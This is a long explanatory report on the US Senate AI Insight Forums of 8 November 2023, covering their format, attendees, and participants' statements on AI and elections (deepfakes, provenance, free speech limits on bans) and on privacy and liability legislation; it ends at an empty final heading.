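# The US Senate AI Insight Forums of November 8, 2023, on Elections and Democracy and on Privacy and Liability

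## How the two meetings worked and what senators said came of them

The AI Insight Forums were nine closed meetings on artificial intelligence that four US senators held with invited experts between September and December 2023. Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Senate majority leader, hosted them with a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The fifth and sixth forums took place on November 8. Eighteen people came in the morning to discuss elections and democracy, and sixteen came in the afternoon to discuss privacy and legal liability.

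Four terms recur in what the participants wrote. Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request. A deepfake is a realistic but fabricated or altered video, audio recording or image of a real person, such as a recording of a candidate saying something she never said. Arguments about liability depend on the difference between a developer, which builds an AI model, and a deployer, which uses it in a product or service, as a bank does when it runs its customer chat on another company's language model.

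### Why Schumer wanted forums as well as hearings

Schumer announced the series in June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in a speech his office published as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. He argued that Congress had decades of experience with labour, health care and defence but almost none with AI, so even experts were unsure what lawmakers should ask. At an ordinary committee hearing, witnesses read opening statements and each member then has five minutes for questions, often on unrelated points. Schumer thought AI would have moved on before that procedure led to a law. He wanted people who disagreed to argue at one table, while the committees kept holding hearings and remained the main drivers of legislation. At an IBM event in July, he said senators and their staffs would "just listen",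 according to VentureBeat's *Senate begins private AI meetings, says tech to impact nearly every area*.

The four hosts added to this case in a policy roadmap published in May 2024 under the name Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. They wrote that AI does not fit within the jurisdiction of any single committee, and that they had hoped for an "unvarnished" exchange among people who seldom meet.

Most of the hosts' argument supports a round-table format, which could also have been used with cameras in the room. Only their hope for candour bears on whether to meet in private, and they did not explain why an audience would have made participants less candid.

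Several senators objected on this point when the series opened in September. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on Schumer's leadership team, said that technology billionaires who wanted to lobby Congress could do it in public. She told the Washington Examiner (2023), in *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*, that senators already had a way to question executives: "It's called a hearing." Witnesses at a hearing sometimes testify under oath, and senators can press them. Fortune (2023) reported that she also complained that the press was excluded. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, refused to attend. The Washington Times (2023) quoted him comparing the event to "a giant cocktail party" for the industry. He worried less about secrecy than about who would write the rules, and told Communications Daily (2023) that legislation should not be "dictated by tech moguls".

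Even earlier, in June, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an outside group that assesses national AI policies, wrote to Schumer to complain about the closed briefings senators had received. The group argued that if senators had learned of risks from AI, the public should have a record of them.

Senators across party lines defended the format. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, saw nothing wrong with an exchange of ideas, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican and frequent critic of technology companies, called Warren's objection odd. Young challenged the critics to name someone missing from the guest list. Rounds pointed out that the guests competed and disagreed with one another.

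These replies answer the complaint about who was invited much better than the complaint that the meetings were closed. They were about the September meeting, but they fit November 8 better. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) shows that around 60 per cent of the September attendees came from high-profile technology companies, while the November panels were far more mixed. Warren's complaint about procedure still applied in full. MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, reported that senators other than the hosts could attend the forums but could not ask questions.

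### The day and the people in the room

Axios listed the elections forum for 10:30 to 12:30 and the privacy and liability forum for 2:30 to 4:30. The afternoon forum met in the Kennedy Caucus Room of the Russell Senate Office Building, according to the cover of *AI: Privacy & Liability*, the written statement that Castro (2023) submitted for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank.

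Each forum had two one-hour parts. In the morning, Schumer and Rounds led the hour on risks to elections, and Schumer and Young led the hour on how AI might improve democratic institutions. Schumer (2023) told participants in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement Fifth AI Insight Forum* that Heinrich could not attend the morning forum. In the afternoon, Schumer and Young were to lead the hour on privacy, and then Heinrich and Rounds were to lead the hour on liability, according to Schumer (2023), *Senator Schumer Opening Statement Sixth AI Insight Forum*.

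The table sorts the 34 participants by type of organisation. The categories are rough because some groups do both research and advocacy.

| Kind of organisation | Elections and democracy (18 people) | Privacy and liability (16 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, consultancies and law firms | Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Chertoff Group | Abridge, Match Group, Venable |
| Trade and professional associations, unions | None | American Association for Justice, American Psychological Association, Consumer Technology Association, Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union |
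| State officials and their associations | Michigan, Utah, National Association of State Election Directors | None |
| Civil rights, advocacy and other non-profit groups | Anti-Defamation League, Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, National Coalition on Black Civic Participation | AI for the People, Center for Democracy and Technology, Color of Change, Common Sense Media, Mozilla Foundation, Public Knowledge |
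| Think tanks and research groups | Brennan Center, Brookings, Cato, Heritage, Hoover, TechFreedom | Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Legal Priorities Project |
| Universities | Stanford | Vanderbilt |

Michigan's secretary of state, Jocelyn Benson, and Utah's lieutenant governor, Deidre Henderson, were the two state officeholders in the morning session. Other participants included Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, and Alex Stamos, who directed the Stanford Internet Observatory. The afternoon session included Bernard Kim, the head of the dating company Match Group, Stuart Appelbaum of the retail workers' union, and Gary Shapiro of the Consumer Technology Association.

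Google, Meta and Microsoft all sent representatives to the forum on elections. None of them took part in the afternoon forum, and neither did OpenAI or Anthropic, so the hour on liability for harm included none of the best-known developers of large models. Zachary Lipton, chief scientific officer of the medical AI company Abridge, took part.

Participants had little time to speak. If the senators had said nothing, dividing the two hours equally would have given each person under seven minutes in the morning and seven and a half in the afternoon. At the fourth forum, a week earlier, sixteen people had the same two hours, and some of them told Miller that they felt rushed.

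Miller lists eleven other senators who came to part of at least one session: Cory Booker, Maria Cantwell, Dick Durbin, John Hickenlooper, Angus King, Amy Klobuchar, Jeff Merkley, Alex Padilla, Jeanne Shaheen, Mark Warner and Raphael Warnock. Ten are Democrats and King is an independent, so Rounds and Young are the only Republicans Miller lists. More than 65 senators had attended the opening forum in September. This was a low turnout for a series meant to build agreement between the parties, although staff also attended and the list does not show which senators sent them.

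### What is public

The senators published no transcript or recording. The record consists of written statements by participants, Schumer's prepared remarks, two short summaries in the May 2024 roadmap, and what people chose to tell reporters. A written statement shows what its author wanted the Senate to read, but it is not evidence that the author raised the point in the room or that anyone replied.

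The sources disagree about one attendee, the representative of the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group. Miller names its chief executive, Linda Lipsen, but the hosts' list names its president, Sean Domnick.

Interviews provide some details that the statements do not. Mark Surman, the president of the Mozilla Foundation, told Miller that he had expected the afternoon panel to treat open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, as a threat to national security. He was surprised to find the discussion less divided than the public debate. This is one person's impression, and his organisation campaigns for open source.

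### What Schumer took from the morning

Schumer ended the elections forum by saying that its purpose had never been to settle on a single solution. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement Fifth AI Insight Forum*, then listed four things he had taken from it:

- AI poses serious risks to democracy and to the integrity of elections if nobody checks it.
- With guardrails in place quickly, AI could strengthen democratic institutions, voter education and civic engagement.
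- Both parties, Congress, the administration, companies and civil society would have to create and enforce those guardrails together.
- Time was short, because 2024 would bring the first national elections since tools that can speed up the spread of false information became widely available.

These are hard to treat as findings because Schumer's opening statement, delivered before any participant had spoken, already contained a version of each one: the danger to elections, the chance to increase civic engagement, the need for everyone in the room to work together, and the need to move fast. He may well have heard things that confirmed his views, but the list does not show whether the eighteen participants changed his mind about anything, and it includes no measure that any of them proposed.

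One of his opening claims was also stronger than it had been in June, when he said that chatbots could now be used to persuade millions of voters individually. In November he told the panel that this had already happened, but gave no example.

In their later summary of the morning meeting, the hosts wrote that some participants thought state and local elections with less media attention might be the biggest targets for AI disinformation and might gain the most from safeguards. Schumer's remarks that day did not include this point, and the summary does not name the participants who made it.

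### What he said about privacy, and about timing

Schumer's office posted his closing statement for every other forum from the second to the ninth, but none for the sixth appears to be public. His account of that afternoon comes from what he told reporters. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer artificial intelligence forums address elections and privacy* reports that he said the whole panel agreed the country needed comprehensive national privacy rules, and that the panellists could not point to a single bill that would supply them.

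Other accounts describe weaker agreement. Miller, who interviewed several participants, found that they "seemed to largely agree" on including privacy rules in AI legislation but differed over details. Six months later, the hosts wrote that "some participants" had seen value in a national privacy standard because it would give developers legal certainty and protect consumers. Perhaps everyone nodded when a senator asked a general question and fewer people spoke up for a particular kind of law, but nobody outside the room can confirm this without a transcript.

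The hosts reported that, on liability, participants said it might be hard to assign responsibility for harm when an algorithm's workings are opaque, when a product has both a developer and a deployer, and when the law is unclear. The hosts reported no agreed remedy.

Schumer said, when asked about his plans for elections, that he would try to pass legislation in "months". He had used the same word in September about AI legislation in general, and a week before the November meetings he had told reporters that committees were "starting to write legislation", as Axios reported. On November 29, after the seventh forum, he repeated the forecast ("months, not days, not years") and put elections among his highest priorities. A week later he was more cautious, saying that "we don't expect we'll be able to legislate in every single area", according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI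 forums of this year* (2023).

### Klobuchar and the companies

Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, chaired the Senate Rules Committee, which oversees federal elections, and had two bills on AI in political advertising before the Senate. The day before the forum, Microsoft announced measures to protect politicians from deepfakes. On the day of the forum, Meta said it would require disclosure when political ads on its platforms used material made or altered with AI. Klobuchar welcomed both announcements in a press release but said "we need laws in place and we can't just rely on voluntary steps."

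Klobuchar also told reporters that Microsoft, Meta and Google had endorsed her legislation during the forum. Miller separately records Microsoft's endorsement of the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, but only the Washington Examiner reports endorsements from Meta and Google, and its article confuses Klobuchar's two bills. It says the Protect Elections Act would require disclaimers on AI-made ads, which is what her other bill would do. A statement from Klobuchar's office, *Klobuchar Statement on Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group Roadmap*, explains that the Protect Elections Act would ban materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates in political ads. The article therefore leaves unclear whether Meta and Google meant to support the ban or the labelling rule, which an advertising company can accept much more easily.

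Klobuchar said on November 8 that the Protect Elections Act needed more sponsors before her committee could take it up. The Senate later failed to pass the election bills, and Issue One, a political reform group, regretted this.

### The other hosts

There are no known public remarks by Rounds, Young or Heinrich about these two meetings in particular. A photograph in The Hill's *Young says labor issues could lead to bipartisan disagreements on AI regulation* (2023) shows Young speaking to reporters after the morning session, but there seems to be no published record of what he said.

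Three weeks later, Young said of the series as a whole that he had expected more disagreement about the role of government and was "a little surprised" to find so little. MeriTalk's *Senate AI Lead Hails Bipartisan Effort Ahead of Forum on IP, Copyright* reported that he thought labour might yet divide the parties but had "not seen those fault lines yet". After the last forums on December 6, Rounds said it was now up to the committees to say what interested them.

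### The roadmap and its force

In May 2024, the four hosts issued their guidance for the committees in a 31-page document usually called the Senate AI roadmap. It is neither a bill nor a committee report, and it is not binding. The hosts described its contents as areas of consensus that deserved consideration from both parties "in the 118th Congress and beyond", and they left the committees to draft legislation.

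The senators' wording suggests they were willing to go further on privacy than on liability. They "support" a comprehensive federal privacy law. On elections, they "encourage" committees and companies to advance the marking of AI-generated content. On liability, they only encourage committees to "consider whether there is a need" for new or clearer standards.

A document like this depends on the people who control the Senate's timetable. In May 2024 Schumer, one of its authors, controlled it. Bills that had not passed expired when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. By May 2025 Senator Klobuchar's office was referring to John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, as majority leader, and Schumer no longer decided what reached the floor.

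## What the election statements warned of and proposed

Most of the dangers that participants described in the morning forum predate AI. Amy Cohen, who directs the National Association of State Election Directors, wrote that officials had always had to correct false messages such as "vote by phone". Her members expected AI to make such problems worse, but she said it was unclear whether AI would create new ones. Participants disagreed about how much difference cheaper tools would make, and about which remedies would work or be constitutional.

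### Propaganda and persuasion

Stamos (2023), who was Facebook's chief security officer during the 2016 election, wrote in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that one person with free tools could now produce 100,000 pieces of English-language propaganda, which had once taken a team of 20 to 40 people in Russia or China. He drew on an experiment that he and colleagues had run, in which a language model wrote propaganda about as persuasive as the articles from real covert campaigns. The experiment supports his claim about quality, but the staffing figure looks like his own extrapolation. Writing is also only part of the job, because a propagandist needs to reach readers.

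Other participants worried about messages tailored to each voter. In *AI Forum statement by Michael Chertoff* (2023), Chertoff feared that language models could mine large sets of personal data to write lies for individual recipients. In *Statement of Jessica Brandt* (2023), Brandt, of the Brookings Institution, expected propagandists to test many messages and spread the ones that worked best.

Two sets of experiments published in December 2025 suggest that AI can persuade people in conversation, but that tailoring its arguments to each person adds little. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and telling it how to argue did so by up to 27 per cent. Giving it personal details about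 the participant made much less difference. The more persuasive models also tended to make more false claims.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested the effect before the 2024 presidential election, when about 2,300 Americans talked with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. These effects are large compared with those of political advertising. But the researchers had recruited people who were willing to hold a conversation, and a campaign would have to find such people itself.

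### Keeping people from voting

Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law gave an example from 2020, before generative AI was widely available. According to *Written Statement of Damon T. Hewitt* (2023), Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl sent 85,000 robocalls, mostly to Black Americans, to discourage them from voting by mail. The calls falsely claimed that voting by mail would give away personal details that could help police find people with old warrants, help credit card companies pursue unpaid debts, and help health officials make people get vaccinated.

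The calls cost $1,000, slightly more than one cent each, plus a few hundred dollars for a voice actor. Burkman and Wohl chose their targets by zip code, but Hewitt warned that imitators could buy lists of individual Black voters for as little as 8 cents a person. At that price, a list of 85,000 people would cost $6,800, almost seven times as much as the calls. The price comes from a 2013 Forbes article about a data broker, so it is only a rough guide.

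On these numbers, AI would have saved Burkman and Wohl very little money, because the scheme was already cheap, but it could have made the calls more convincing. Hewitt pointed out that a caller could now clone the voice of an election official or a relative, record the script in many languages, and follow up with matching emails and social media messages.

Something close to this happened in January 2024, when a political consultant, Steven Kramer, sent New Hampshire voters a phone message that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them to save their votes for November instead of voting in the primary. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that fears about deepfakes have not come true and that this was perhaps the closest they came. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. In the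 Burkman and Wohl case, a federal court issued a restraining order and later found that the men had broken the Voting Rights Act. Existing law can be used against people who make such calls, but usually after voters have heard them, and Hewitt called that kind of remedy "woefully insufficient".

False local voting information may be harder to catch. In *AI Insight Forum*, Michigan's secretary of state, Benson (2023), imagined one voter getting a text about long lines at his precinct while another saw a post claiming that flooding had moved her polling place. AI makes it easy to write many such messages with the names of real polling sites, and it can translate them into languages that fact-checkers are less likely to monitor. Benson suggested that Congress consider tougher sentences for people who use AI to commit existing voting crimes.

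Cohen was especially worried about fake audio. Few voters know what their local election officials sound like, and audio lacks the visual flaws, such as misshapen hands, that can expose a fake image. People who receive a suspicious call can rarely record it, so officials spend a long time investigating each report.

Brandt doubted that AI would make much difference to some of these schemes. She wrote that it was unclear why anyone would use it for robocalls with false polling instructions when simpler recordings, or real clips taken out of context, would probably work as well. The 2020 robocalls support her point. She thought a call that could listen and reply would be more novel.

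Ari Cohn, a free speech lawyer who also took part, found no data showing the damage that others predicted. The lack of data was a reason for caution about new laws, but it was weak evidence that the damage would never come, because by November 2023 the tools had been widely available for only about a year.

### Flooding offices, breaking in and denying the truth

Brandt's objection is weaker when the quantity of material is itself the problem. Norden (2023), who works on elections at the Brennan Center for Justice, gave an example in *AI Insight Forum*. Some states let private citizens challenge other people's voter registrations, and in 2022 activist groups filed tens of thousands of challenges. AI could compare registration records with databases scraped from the web and fill in the forms. An outdated address can produce a false match, and the election office then has to deal with the challenge.

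His other example was from 2017, when bots sent the Federal Communications Commission millions of comments in favour of repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers treat all traffic equally. Hundreds of thousands of the comments were nominally unique but shared the same sentence structure. A current language model could vary them much more.

Norden suggested that states could limit the evidence that challengers may use, and that agencies could ignore comments if someone had used bots to misrepresent how many people were behind them. People who used AI to help write their own comments would be unaffected. These proposals seem much narrower than US-style campaign regulation because they address the abuse without restricting political argument.

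Chertoff was most concerned about attackers who break into a trusted system, plant false information there and send it to chosen targets. His example, which predates generative AI, was a 2020 scheme in which attackers took voter records from a state election website and sent voters threatening emails in the name of the Proud Boys, a far-right group. US prosecutors charged two Iranians over the scheme. AI makes such break-ins easier because it can write convincing emails and imitate a colleague's voice. Cohen noted that election offices are exposed because voters send them important documents as attachments, which staff have to open.

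Several participants also warned of the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as an AI fake. No one has to make a deepfake for this to work. In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Eisenstat (2023), who worked on technology at the Anti-Defamation League, described photographs of victims of the October 7 attack on Israel. Several sources verified the photographs, but by then many people had decided not to believe them.

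Huddleston (2023), of the Cato Institute, was more relaxed. She argued in *Statement of Jennifer Huddleston* that growing scepticism could be healthy if it led people to examine what they see. That is plausible for a doctored advertisement, but less reassuring for an official trying to convince voters that a real count is accurate.

Utah's lieutenant governor, Deidre Henderson, thought elections lacked public trust more than anything else. She reported that trust in Utah's elections rose by nearly 10 per cent after a 2022 campaign in which the state ran advertisements and county clerks opened their offices to visitors. She gave no details of how trust was measured, so it is hard to know how much of the rise the campaign caused.

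### Labels, watermarks and provenance

The most popular remedies would tell voters where content came from. Watermarking puts a visible or machine-readable mark in AI-generated content. Content provenance is verifiable information attached to a piece of media that shows where it came from and how it was changed.

Norden wanted Congress to make campaigns and other paid political advertisers label AI-generated material that shows candidates or events in substantially misleading ways. He also wanted labels on some chatbots that campaigns use to talk to voters. He asked Congress only to "explore" making watermarks mandatory for AI developers.

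In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Parsons (2023) of Adobe went further on provenance, asking Congress to require it in all digital campaign content and to require platforms to preserve it. Parsons described Adobe's preferred system, Content Credentials, in which software attaches a digitally signed record of who made an image, when, with which tools and with what edits. Viewers click an icon to read the record, and the signature reveals any tampering. If someone removes the record by taking a screenshot, an invisible watermark or a search for a matching stored copy may recover it.

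In *Protecting Elections and Safeguarding Democracy in the Age of AI*, Masterson (2023) wrote that Microsoft already attached these credentials to every picture from its Bing Image Creator. He also wanted campaigns to be able to mark their own videos and photographs as authentic. Google had chosen a simpler rule, requiring political advertisers to disclose their use of AI, and Meta announced a similar one on the day of the forum.

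Some of these recommendations came from people with a stake in the technology. Adobe and Microsoft helped develop the standard behind Content Credentials. Chertoff, who also recommended provenance, disclosed that he advised Truepic, another company in the coalition that developed the standard.

The main weakness of watermarks is that a forger can use software that doesn't add them. Stamos warned that heavy reliance on watermarks could make unmarked fakes from open-source tools look legitimate. Parsons hoped that voters would learn to distrust anything without credentials. This might work if nearly every camera, editing program and platform supported credentials. Until then, a bystander's genuine phone video would often lack them, and a politician caught on film could cite their absence to cast doubt on the video.

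Cohen wrote that a watermark had to be readable by humans and consistent across the internet, because most voters would not use a technical tool to verify an image, especially on an emotional subject.

Eisenstat raised a different problem while Parsons was in the room. According to Miller, she cited a report by the Australian outlet Crikey that Adobe had been selling AI-generated images of the war between Israel and Hamas. Adobe had labelled the images as synthetic when it licensed them, but Eisenstat said this did not prevent the harm once they spread online. In her written statement, she also said that social media algorithms can promote a false image whatever its original label.

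Huddleston objected that broad labelling rules would cover harmless edits, such as a filter on a photograph, and that viewers would tire of the warnings. Parsons partly agreed. He gave the example of a candidate who uses AI to remove the background from a real photograph of herself shaking hands with voters. A label reading only "AI" would not tell people whether to trust the photograph. Parsons wanted to give people more information, while Huddleston preferred to let companies try different policies. Norden's focus on misleading content avoids many of the trivial cases but requires someone to decide what is misleading.

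### Cohn's argument against bans

Stamos proposed that Congress ban all use of generative AI in regulated political advertisements. Cohn's objections apply to this proposal and, less obviously, to narrower bans on deceptive content.

He starts from the premise that the First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind. TechFreedom, the think tank where he works, quoted him in September 2023 as saying that AI "does not change that basic fact". When a law restricts political speech because of its content, the government normally has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Showing that the speech is false is not enough. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. The government has more room to punish lies that cause specific harms, such as fraud and defamation.

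Cohn then pointed to advertisements in which a cloned voice speaks words that the politician really said or wrote. In 2023, for example, a group supporting Ron DeSantis used an imitation of Trump's voice to read one of Trump's social media posts. A ban that depends on whether a recording is authentic could cover this advertisement, even though the words were Trump's own, and could still allow misleading edits of real footage made without AI.

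A reasonable reply is that hearing a politician say something is different from reading it. A cloned voice can add anger or mockery that was not in the original, and listeners may think he said it in public. But these concerns support telling them that the voice is artificial, which is a smaller restriction than a ban.

California's experience suggests that Cohn was right about the legal risk. In 2024 the state banned certain deceptive election content and required labels on parody. Christopher Kohls, who had used a cloned voice to parody a Harris advertisement, sued. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law that October, finding that the required label could fill the screen of a video like Kohls's. He struck the law down in August 2025. He also rejected a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, because it conflicted with Section 230, the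 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others.

These rulings do not settle whether every such ban is unconstitutional. A law that covered only realistic fakes of candidates and exempted parody would have a better chance of being upheld.

Cohn and Norden both accepted a narrower ban, on knowingly spreading false information about how, when or where to vote. Norden would also require an intent to stop or deter people from voting. Such a law would cover facts that officials can check, like the date of an election, and would apply whether or not the liar used AI. The Supreme Court remarked in 2018 that it did not doubt states could prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

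Cohn cited United States v. Mackey, a case about this kind of lie. Before the 2016 election, Douglass Mackey posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him in 2023 of conspiring to deprive people of their rights. In July 2025 a federal appeals court ordered his acquittal because prosecutors had not proved that he knowingly joined a conspiracy. The court did not decide whether the First Amendment protected his posts. Its decision strengthens the case for Norden's proposal, because a conspiracy law does not cover someone who spreads such a lie alone.

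### What became of the proposals in Congress

Klobuchar's bills took the two approaches that participants debated. In May 2023, she and two other Democrats introduced the disclaimer bill, the REAL Political Ads Act, which covers AI-generated images and video. She introduced the ban, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, that September with Hawley, Chris Coons and Susan Collins as co-sponsors. Huddleston's worry about label fatigue applies to the disclaimer bill, and most of Cohn's argument applies to the ban.

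In 2024 Klobuchar introduced another disclaimer bill, the AI Transparency in Elections Act, with Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican. In May the Rules Committee approved this bill and the ban by nine votes to two, and also approved a third bill on guidance for election officials. Americans for Prosperity (2024), a conservative advocacy group, opposed all three and called them "a solution in search of a problem". None became law. Klobuchar reintroduced the ban in 2025.

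In its roadmap, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group endorsed several bills by name in other areas, but its passage on elections mentioned neither the disclaimer bill nor the ban. The four hosts encouraged watermarking and provenance, asked companies to protect voters against "objectively false" AI content while respecting the First Amendment, and supported grants to help local election offices prepare for AI.

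The hosts took up much of what Adobe wanted. In their section on transparency, they asked committees to consider whether platforms should have to preserve provenance information. They also encouraged platforms to display it by default, which would partly meet Cohen's demand for marks that people can read. They did not take up Norden's proposed ban on lies about voting, although people on both sides of the free speech argument supported it.

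In *Statement of Melanie L. Campbell*, Campbell, of the National Coalition on Black Civic Participation, suggested that Congress learn from the states and recommended Michigan's pending bills on deepfakes and AI disclaimers as a possible model. Michigan enacted the bills later that month. She also asked for a federal task force to monitor AI's effects on the 2024 election in real time.

In a March 2026 letter to Adobe, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) described voluntary industry efforts and a "patchwork of state laws" as some of the only meaningful protections against manipulated media before that year's midterms. Warner called these protections imperfect and no substitute for comprehensive federal legislation.

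## What the privacy statements asked Congress to do

The United States has no general privacy law. Separate federal laws protect health records, financial data and information about young children, and some states have passed broader laws. Most of the participants who wrote about privacy for the afternoon forum wanted Congress to pass a national law covering all kinds of personal data, but they disagreed about what it should stop companies from doing.

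### From training data to profiling

Companies need large datasets to train AI models, which gives them another reason to gather personal information. *Statement of Samir Jain* (Jain, 2023), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, gives the example of Clearview AI. The company collected billions of pictures of faces from the internet and built a system that can identify almost anyone.

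A trained model can then reveal some of this data. Jain warned that generative AI sometimes memorises personal details and repeats them to strangers. Even if a model never repeats a record, an attacker who studies its answers can sometimes work out whether the record was in its training data, because models usually make better predictions about examples they were trained on. If the model recommends HIV treatments, finding that a person's record was used suggests that the person has HIV. Jain wanted developers to test for such attacks and to consider differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise during training to hide the influence of any one record.

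AI can also infer things that people never disclosed. Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), noted that it can detect rare genetic conditions from a photograph of a child's face. Jain said that Xerox had found that employees with long commutes, which can be estimated from a home address, were more likely to quit. Because they also tended to come from poorer neighbourhoods, the company decided not to screen job applicants by commuting time.

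People tell chatbots a lot about their health and money. In his opening remarks, Schumer warned that AI could manipulate people emotionally and "even risks taking the place of friends or significant relationships." Castro said a data breach could expose someone's conversations with an AI therapist or girlfriend. In *Written Testimony of Arthur C. Evans Jr*, Evans (2023), the head of the American Psychological Association, wanted companies to tell users of mental health tools what data they store, who can see it and what happens to it after they stop using the tool. These disclosures would help people protect their private information but would not stop a chatbot from exploiting a lonely user.

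Evans also warned developers against simply repurposing adult products for young people. He thought the risks were probably greatest in early adolescence, but knew of no data showing an age at which they end. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, sent an adviser, Tracy Pizzo Frey. Miller lists children's online safety among the subjects the panel discussed.

### Workers and minorities

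Appelbaum, the retail workers' leader, wrote that Amazon warehouse workers had to install an app on their own phones that could access their location, photographs, camera and microphone. Handheld scanners timed the gaps between tasks, and managers disciplined workers whose gaps were too long. In some buildings the toilets were so far away that a visit could make the gap too long. He feared that constant tracking would also discourage workers from talking about forming a union. Most of his examples came from Amazon, whose warehouse workers his union had tried to organise, and he gave no figures for how common these practices were elsewhere.

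In *Statement to the United States Senate Insight Forum on Artificial Intelligence*, Robinson (2023), who leads the racial justice group Color of Change, cited a 2019 study of an algorithm that hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. Black patients had to be much sicker than white patients before the algorithm recommended them for the same care.

In *AI for the People Remarks on AI Liability*, Nkonde, the non-profit's founder, described Fog Data Science, a company that buys smartphone location data and sells police access to a searchable database. She thought this could amount to a warrantless search. Robinson asked Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would restrict such purchases by government agencies. The House passed a version in April 2024, but the Senate did not.

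### The American Data Privacy and Protection Act

Robinson also wanted Congress to enact the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA). So did Lewis, the head of the consumer group Public Knowledge, and Surman (2023), of the Mozilla Foundation. Nkonde recommended parts of it as a model. The House Energy and Commerce Committee had approved the bill by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, but the full House never voted on it, and it expired in January 2023.

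Its central rule, set out in Section 101, was data minimisation. A company could collect, keep and use personal data only as far as was reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide what a customer had asked for, or for a listed permitted purpose such as security. A weather app could check a user's location to give a forecast, but it could not build a year's record of the user's movements to sell.

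Companies in the United States have generally relied on notice and consent instead. They publish a privacy policy and treat using the service as agreement to it. Jain called it a fiction that users read these policies and make informed choices. Lewis argued that minimisation would help companies too, because they would know which data they could use for training, and thieves cannot steal data a company never collected.

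The bill would also have banned uses of personal data that discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics, and required large companies to assess their algorithms for harm. Lewis considered these civil rights provisions a necessary part of any effective privacy law.

People would have gained the right to see, correct and delete their data. Lewis called deletion "an especially powerful tool" where AI was concerned. Surman was less sure, and asked how people could object once a company had irreversibly trained a model on their data. A company can easily delete a record from a database, but removing that record's influence from a model may require retraining it. Limits on collection apply before training, so they seem likely to do more good.

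The ADPPA would have done less about AI than its supporters implied. It exempted most information that people had made public online, a major source of training data. It also exempted employers' data about their employees, so it would not have covered most of Appelbaum's examples, although he too wanted data minimisation written into law.

The ADPPA was a compromise on two old disputes. It would have preempted, or overridden, most state privacy laws, which companies wanted, and in return would have let individuals sue over some violations, which consumer groups wanted. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, objected that Californians might lose protections they already had. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, thought the bill's enforcement was too weak.

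### Castro's doubts and the companies' terms

Castro thought people were overreacting to AI. He described a "technology panic cycle" in which critics exaggerate the dangers of a new technology and the public loses interest once most of the predicted harms fail to appear. Search engines, for example, once made it easy to find credit card numbers and passwords on the internet, but people became more careful about what they published, and Google built a tool for removing personal details from its results.

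This comparison works better for public web pages than for trained models, which have no entry for Google to remove. Castro also wrote that fears fade because courts clarify the law and companies respond to public criticism. That weakens his case for waiting, since some of the harms may be avoided because people worried about them and acted.

He still wanted a national privacy law that would apply whether or not a company used AI, override state laws and give people basic rights, such as the right to opt out of data collection. This is far from the data minimisation Jain wanted, which requires a company to have a good reason before it starts collecting data. An opt-out lets a company collect data until a customer objects, and most customers never will.

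Stu Ingis, chairman of the law firm Venable, has spent decades building business coalitions on data policy. In his statement, Ingis (2023) supported a national law that overrides state laws, but preferred self-regulation to "broad restrictions" on data. He argued that developers need comprehensive data to make their systems accurate and to check them for bias.

Jain agreed in part. He thought training data had to be representative, so he distrusted consent as the main safeguard, because the dataset would be skewed if some groups consented less often than others. He wanted developers to leave out sources known to contain a lot of identifying information, and especially sensitive data such as biometrics. Surman, by contrast, called informed consent a "core pillar" of data collection, and Nkonde wanted Congress to make developers ask permission to use source data. She relied on a 2023 Supreme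 Court ruling against the Andy Warhol Foundation over a portrait of the musician Prince. That case concerned a photographer's copyright, so it gives little help to someone whose medical details end up in a training set.

In *Written Statement of Gary Shapiro*, Shapiro (2023), of the Consumer Technology Association, insisted that states should not be able to add requirements to a federal privacy law. He said that failing to pass a federal law would cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. That figure is an estimate by Castro's think tank of the cost of 50 separate state laws. Fewer than half the states had passed a privacy law by mid-2026, so the cost so far is presumably much lower.

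Bernard Kim's company, Match Group, supported "reasonable legislation" that would give companies legal protection like that of Section 230 if they built industry-standard safety and privacy into their AI products. Match said it already collected only "necessary and proportionate" data, which is close to the ADPPA's test, but it did not ask Congress to impose that test on everyone.

### How far the agreement went

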